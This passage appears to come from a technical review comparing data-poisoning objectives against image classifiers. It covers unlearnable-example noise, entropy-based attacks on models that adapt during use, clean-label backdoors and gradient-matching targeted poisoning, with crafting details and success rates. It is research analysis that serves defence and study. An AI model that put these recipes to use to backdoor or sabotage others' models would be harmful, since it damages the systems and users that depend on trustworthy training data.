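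The same mechanism may explain a more elaborate poison from 2022, robust error-minimising noise (REM). *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes REM as noise optimised to keep the loss low even after an adversary perturbs the image again. When Tao and colleagues tested REM against victims with the same limit as the poison, clean accuracy rose to 85.63% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 33.09%, close to the results of their own method. Crafting the poison took about 22 hours with REM, compared with 36 minutes with their method.

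### How the victim's training changes the ranking

Tao and colleagues also compared several poisons on both kinds of victim. All the poisons below have a limit of 8/255, and the last row is the version without augmentation.

| Poison | Standard victim, clean images | Adversarially trained victim, clean images | Adversarially trained victim, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.23% | 82.17% | 46.99% |
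| Loss-maximising, standard crafting model (Fowl and colleagues) | 8.60% | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Loss-minimising, updated crafting model (Huang and colleagues) | 22.72% | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| Loss-minimising, slightly robust crafting model | 75.92% | 88.07% | 35.44% |

The loss-maximising poisons of Fowl and colleagues have the largest effect in both columns for clean images, although that effect is only 5 points when the victim is adversarially trained. They barely reduce robustness, and the poison that does reduce it is the weakest against standard victims. Minimising the loss isn't enough to reduce robustness, since the loss-minimising poisons of Huang and colleagues don't reduce it at all.

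A better-controlled comparison uses the slightly robust model to craft both loss-maximising and loss-minimising poisons. On SVHN, the loss-maximising poisons reduced the adversarially trained victim's clean accuracy from 93.95% to 87.50%, while the loss-minimising ones raised it to 96.06%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.50% to 42.48% with the loss-maximising poisons and to 35.43% with the loss-minimising ones. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. The better objective depends on whether the poisoner wants to damage clean accuracy or robustness.

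Tao and colleagues suggest that Fowl and colleagues' robust crafting model failed mainly because they maximised the loss. This explanation doesn't fit well, because Fowl and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of standard victims, and the loss-minimising poison from a slightly robust model also does badly on that measure, leaving accuracy at 75.92%.

Targeted poisoning shows a similar reversal when the crafting model changes. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) adapted the method of Geiping and colleagues, which perturbs training images so that they change the network's weights much as training on the target image with the wrong label would. They perturbed 4% of CIFAR-10 by up to 16/255, and their adversarially trained victims used a perturbation limit of 2/255.

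| Poisoning success on ResNet-18 victims | Standard victim | Adversarially trained victim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard crafting model | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust crafting model | 40.0% | 62.5% |

Besides changing the crafting model, Zhang and colleagues added a small term that raises the loss on the poisons and left out augmentation. The robust version failed to make adversarially trained VGG-11 networks misclassify the unperturbed target image, so its advantage may not carry over to other architectures.

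Recent work mostly supports matching the poison to how the victim trains. Zhu and colleagues reported in March 2026 that EntF, a poison designed for adversarially trained victims, is ineffective against standard ones. REM is a partial exception. In the same experiments, it lowered a standard ResNet-18's accuracy to 22.94%, though the class-targeted PGD method lowered it further, to 11.21%.

Claims that a new poison resists adversarial training need a baseline model that was adversarially trained on clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained victim reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than training on the original data. This implies a clean-data accuracy of roughly 95%, which is typical of standard training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training usually achieves much less than that on CIFAR-10 even without poisoning,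 so part of the drop probably comes from the defence.

DUNE, a May 2026 method by Wang and colleagues, keeps targeted PGD with cross-entropy and moves each class towards a fixed wrong class, much as Fowl and colleagues do, but it uses several crafting models and shifts the brightness of each colour channel. Averaged over seven defences, DUNE leaves victims with lower accuracy than 12 earlier methods do, and its strength therefore comes from changes other than the loss. The colour shifts have to keep the image looking similar to the original but have no fixed per-pixel limit, so the 2021 theorem's guarantee covers a victim only if the total change happens to fit within the victim's training limit.

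No published work appears to test Carlini-Wagner poisons on adversarially trained victim models. On standard ResNet-18 victims, they were 42 points weaker than PGD poisons. That gap should mostly disappear if the victim trains adversarially with a perturbation limit of 8/255, because even PGD poisons then leave it with 77% to 84% accuracy, at most a few points below what training on clean data would give.

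## Evidence from other forms of poisoning

The 42-point gap between PGD and Carlini-Wagner poisons was measured in availability poisoning. Test-time poisoning, backdoors and targeted poisoning use perturbations for other purposes, so an objective that works well in one setting may do badly in another.

### Models that adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation lets a deployed model adjust to conditions that its training data did not cover, such as blur or fog. Incoming images have no labels, so the model needs another learning signal. TENT, one of the simplest methods, makes predictions more confident by adjusting some of the network's normalisation parameters to minimise prediction entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. Entropy is zero when the prediction is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely.

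Su and colleagues compared several objectives for poisoning such models, using 40 steps of PGD for each. Their attacker supplies half of the incoming images, knows the model's original weights but not its current ones, and cannot see other users' images. The perturbation limit is 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. The table gives the error rate on other users' unperturbed images, so a higher number means a stronger poison. The CIFAR figures are averages over seven adaptation methods and the ImageNet figures over four. The "-C" datasets contain artificially corrupted images.

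| Crafting objective | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.28% | 37.77% | 60.30% |
| Maximise cross-entropy for the true class | 18.71% | 35.93% | 63.26% |
| Minimise cross-entropy for the next class in the list | 19.21% | 32.99% | – |
| Minimise cross-entropy for the true class | 21.72% | 46.43% | – |
| Maximise entropy | 21.73% | 46.91% | 65.72% |
| Balanced low entropy | 35.61% | 48.69% | 63.96% |
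| Notch high entropy | 36.25% | 53.65% | 68.04% |

The last two objectives are new. The balanced low-entropy objective moves each class towards a different wrong class, one that the model tends to confuse it with. The notch high-entropy objective minimises the cross-entropy between the prediction and a target that gives the true class zero probability and all wrong classes equal probability. Liu, Wang and Gao's bounded loss for availability poisoning has the same optimum.

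The two objectives that Fowl and colleagues used for their strongest availability poisons are the weakest here on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR100-C, they lower the average error. For cross-entropy maximisation, the drop comes entirely from TENT, whose error falls from 60.25% to 42.36%, and RPL, whose error falls from 47.12% to 39.04%. Error rises for the other five methods, though by less than half a percentage point for two. TENT does badly on this dataset even without an attack, since its 60.25% error is higher than the 46.23% of the same model with no adaptation.

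The gradient of the entropy suggests why poisons might help TENT. Its derivative with respect to logit $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k(\log p_k+H)$$

With two classes, the gradient of TENT's entropy loss with respect to each logit has a magnitude of 0.22 when the model is 80% confident and 0.05 when it is 99% confident. PGD with cross-entropy produces confident mistakes, so the poisoned half of the data probably causes only small updates, and TENT drifts less than it would on clean images.

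Su and colleagues attribute the strength of high-entropy poisons to the large updates they cause. This explanation can't hold at the exact optimum, because the derivative is also zero when the wrong classes share the probability equally. It is plausible when predictions are spread out but uneven, as they would tend to be after a limited number of PGD steps on an approximate copy of the model.

#### The objective and the rest of the recipe

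The new objectives also benefit from two other changes. Su and colleagues keep updating their copy of the model using the model's outputs on the attacker's images, and they add a regularisation term that keeps the internal features of each perturbed image close to those of the original. An ablation separates these effects. The next table gives the average error on CIFAR100-C for three adaptation methods, TENT, EATA and SAR, which average 41.36% without an attack.

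| Objective | Original model, no regularisation | Original model, regularisation | Updated copy, no regularisation | Updated copy, regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise cross-entropy | 36.15% | – | – | – |
| Next class in the list | 32.75% | – | – | – |
| Balanced low entropy | 32.67% | 45.15% | 34.18% | 54.83% |
| Notch high entropy | 54.54% | 54.94% | 48.44% | 62.01% |

The first column is the fairest comparison. With the same crafting model and no regularisation, the notch objective produces 18 points more error than cross-entropy maximisation, so the choice of objective can matter a great deal in this setting. The target class matters much less, since picking an easily confused class gives almost the same result as picking the next class in the list.

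The rest of the recipe matters too. Adding both changes strengthens the low-entropy objective by 22 points, more than the gap between the notch objective and cross-entropy.

The best objective also depends on how the victim model adapts. On CIFAR10-C, the notch objective raises TENT's error to 73.86%, compared with 54.07% for balanced low entropy. The order reverses against EATA, which filters out uncertain predictions. Its error is 29.73% under the notch objective and 45.20% under balanced low entropy. Adding a similar filter to simple entropy minimisation also reverses the order. When the victim adds data augmentation and a slowly changing average of its weights, both attacks leave the error at about 20%, close to TENT's 19.72% without an attack.

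Extra PGD steps help less against TENT than in availability poisoning. The notch objective causes 66.95% error with 10 steps, 74.36% with 20 and 73.86% with 40. With a step size of 0.01, 20 steps are too few to reach the perturbation limit.

#### AutoAttack as a poison

Su and colleagues also tried poisoning with AutoAttack. On CIFAR10-C, averaged over four adaptation methods, AutoAttack raises the error from 18.27% to 20.91%, compared with 18.70% for PGD with cross-entropy and 36.29% for the notch objective. AutoAttack is a stronger test-time attack than PGD, but it is the weaker poison on ImageNet-C, where it raises the error from 60.30% to 60.93% and PGD raises it to 63.26%.

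This result provides little evidence about the margin objective, even though one of AutoAttack's components uses a rescaled margin. At a limit of 0.3, the cross-entropy component probably makes an undefended network misclassify nearly every image before the other components are needed.

The study includes neither an ordinary margin objective nor the KL objective from TRADES. Adding KL would require a random start, because the pseudocode starts PGD from the unperturbed image.

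### Clean-label backdoors

If a backdoor attacker only adds the trigger to correctly labelled images, the model can classify them by their ordinary content, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that even with the trigger on a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

This is why they perturb the images first. Their attack runs 100 steps of PGD against an adversarially trained model, and large perturbations made against such a model tend to resemble another class. They varied the norm and size of the perturbation, and the attack succeeded more often with larger perturbations. To keep the labels plausible, they chose an $\ell_2$ limit of 300 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 1.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is two-thirds of the largest $\ell_2$ size that a limit of 8/255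 allows. With 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack then succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes.

Making an image hard to classify is not enough by itself. Turner and colleagues also used a generative network to blend images with those of another class, which worked less well than PGD. Adding a little random noise usually helped, but adding a lot made the attack ineffective. Turner and colleagues suggest that blurred or noisy images contain so little usable content that the model can fit them with only a weak association between the trigger and the label. That association is then too weak to override the content of a clear image at test time. A PGD perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn to rely on the trigger despite strong evidence for another label.

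This explanation resembles the wrong-class account of availability poisoning, and the two attacks become the same when every image in a class is poisoned. When Turner and colleagues did this to the target class, the model misclassified clean images of that class because it relied entirely on the trigger.

These experiments did not vary the loss, so they can't rank the three objectives. If the proposed explanation is right, a margin attack with $\kappa=0$ should make a weaker backdoor than cross-entropy, because it stops adding wrong-class features once the crafting model misclassifies the example. KL and cross-entropy might also differ more here than in availability poisoning, because adversarially trained crafting models are usually less confident.

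A weak result would need careful interpretation, because the success of this backdoor depends heavily on the set-up. In a benchmark that Geiping and colleagues cite, the method succeeded in only 1% of trials on average, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

### Targeted poisoning

Suppose a targeted attacker wants the victim model to label a particular photograph of an otter "Labrador". Training the model on the otter with that label would work, but the attacker can't control labels. Geiping and colleagues perturb real Labrador pictures so that training on them changes the network's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would.

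This is called gradient matching. If $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the otter picture and $t$ is the label "Labrador", the attacker minimises

$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x_{\text{tar}};\theta^*),t),\;\sum_i\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i)\Big)$$

These gradients are with respect to the weights $\theta$, not the pixels. The first defines the weight change the attacker wants, and the second is the change the poisons would cause. The loss in the second gradient should match the victim's training loss, but the attacker can choose a different loss for the first.

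In *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, Zheng and Li allow either cross-entropy or the Carlini-Wagner loss with $\kappa=100$. Their method estimates the desired weight change and perturbs the poisons so that the training loss falls when the weights move that way. Because it avoids second derivatives, a crafting step on a VGG-13 network takes 36 seconds, compared with 72 for MetaPoison. When the attacker knows the victim's architecture, 88 of 90 attempts succeed.

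Zheng and Li do not compare the two losses or specify which one produced these results. They use the Carlini-Wagner loss to evaluate the finished attack, by measuring how confidently the victim mislabels the target image. The attack already succeeds 98% of the time, so a comparison on the same task could show at most a small improvement.

Judging by their logit gradients, the two losses should start out almost identical. For a target image with predicted probabilities $p$, cross-entropy towards class $t$ has the logit gradient $p-e_t$, while the Carlini-Wagner loss has $e_{i^*}-e_t$, where $i^*$ is the highest-scoring class other than $t$. If the clean model is 99% sure that the picture shows an otter, every entry of $p$ is within 0.01 of the matching entry of $e_{i^*}$, so the two gradients are equally close. The cap doesn't interfere, because "Labrador" would have to lead by 100 logits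 to reach it.

In Geiping and colleagues' method, the crafting model stays fixed, so this near-equality holds throughout. Zheng and Li instead keep training their crafting models on the poisons. If the target image starts to move into the chosen class, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks while the Carlini-Wagner gradient keeps its full size. Zheng and Li use the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps and would remove some of that difference.

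Geiping and colleagues also prove that gradient matching lowers the attack loss at every training step if the training and attack gradients stay well under 90 degrees apart and the steps are small enough. The proof applies to any attack loss with a lower bound and a smoothly changing gradient. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, but an uncapped margin has no lower bound, and the gradient of a capped margin jumps whenever a different class becomes the highest-scoring competitor. This gives cross-entropy a small theoretical advantage, though real networks may not meet the smoothness condition with any loss.

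#### Changing the whole poisoning objective

Larger changes to the objective have much clearer effects. Within the same framework, Geiping and colleagues replaced gradient matching with two older objectives that move the poisons' internal features towards those of the target image. The table shows how often the victim gave the target image the chosen label. The perturbation limits were 32/255 for the small network and 16/255 for the ResNet-18.

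| Objective | Six-layer convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye (feature matching) | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs (feature collision) | 52.50% | 1.25% |

Feature matching was designed for victims that reuse an existing network and retrain only part of it. A victim trained from scratch learns new features, so a match in the crafting model's features may not hold in the victim's. The older objectives still do fairly well on the small network, as the Carlini-Wagner availability poisons did on GoogLeNet, so testing a single architecture can give a misleading impression of how much the objective matters.

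Augmentation during crafting is almost as important on ResNet-18. When the victim augments its training images, omitting augmentation from crafting lowers the attack's success rate from 91.25% to 32.50%. Cosine similarity is usually the best measure of similarity between gradients, but squared Euclidean distance gives a stronger attack on some thin networks.

These experiments are too small to detect a difference of a few points between cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss. Each success rate comes from ten target images with eight victim models per image, and the standard error for gradient matching is 3.87 points on ResNet-18 and 9.43 on the small network.

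### Objectives in newer work

Cross-entropy remains common in newer poisoning methods, but some change what it measures, and others replace it.

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, poison models that learn the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as a sequence of tasks. They run 40 steps of PGD with cross-entropy towards the label of a different task. The "attraction" version selects the perturbation with the lowest loss for that label, and the "repulsion" version selects the one with the highest.

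Both versions reduce accuracy on a task to near zero in most cases when they perturb that task's own training data. When they perturb the preceding task's data instead, the results are mixed, and accuracy on the next task sometimes rises. The timing therefore matters more than whether the attacker minimises or maximises the loss.

According to the paper's formulas, attraction and repulsion take the same PGD steps, which lower the loss, and differ only in which of the resulting perturbations they keep. This makes the similarity between them less surprising. An attack whose steps raised the loss might behave differently.

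Keeping the loss and changing the optimiser had little effect in Huang and colleagues' test, where L-BFGS, which uses estimates of curvature, replaced PGD.

In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu and colleagues craft CIFAR-10 poisons in 41 seconds with a linear classifier, compared with about 11 hours for Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted PGD. The linear-classifier poisons leave a ResNet-18 with 12.87% accuracy, and the PGD poisons leave it with 19.11%. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 50 widens the gap, raising accuracy to 50.87% for the linear-classifier poisons and 78.69% for the PGD poisons. This comparison changes both the loss and the crafting model, so it can't separate their effects.

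#### When some of the data is clean

Liu and colleagues also tested eight availability poisons, including loss-minimising noise, class-targeted PGD and synthetic patterns, on partly poisoned datasets. Victim accuracy ranges from 8.94% to 30.22% when every image is poisoned, but only from 88.74% to 90.62% when half are, so the choice of method hardly matters in the half-poisoned case.

The ranking can also change with the fraction of data poisoned. SEP, which crafts perturbations using several checkpoints from one training run, is the strongest of the eight when the whole dataset is poisoned but the weakest when 90% is poisoned. At 90%, it leaves 82.47% accuracy, compared with 70.37% for loss-minimising noise.

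Liu and colleagues explain the weakness of partial poisoning by comparing the weight gradients from clean and poisoned images. If these gradients are perpendicular, a small training step on the poisons neither raises nor lowers the loss on clean images. After ten epochs of training on class-targeted PGD poisons, the gradients are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.017. But the similarity is above 0.9 for the first three epochs, so training on the poisons initially helps the model with clean images too. The measurements come from models trained only on poisoned data, and the gradients might behave differently in a mixed dataset.

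Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, report a poison that does more damage in a mixed dataset. They do not use a classifier's loss. Instead, they try to maximise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the data. Their method estimates the probability of each class at a perturbed image $x'_i$ from the labels of the other images, giving more weight to similar ones. It then uses projected gradient ascent to maximise

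$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\max_c\hat{p}(c\mid x'_i)\Big)$$

This tends to move each image towards similar images from other classes, so that its label becomes ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only on the clean half of the data reaches 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half raises accuracy to 92.51% if it is poisoned with an existing method, but lowers it to 69.68% if it is poisoned with the new one. Changing the objective therefore lowers accuracy by about 23 points in a setting where the eight methods that Liu and colleagues tested were nearly indistinguishable.

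Zhang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed data cannot fall below its starting value. But the victim's accuracy is measured on clean images, where the classes are as distinct as before. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a victim could learn the right features from ambiguous images and still do well on clean ones, though the experiments show that this usually doesn't happen.
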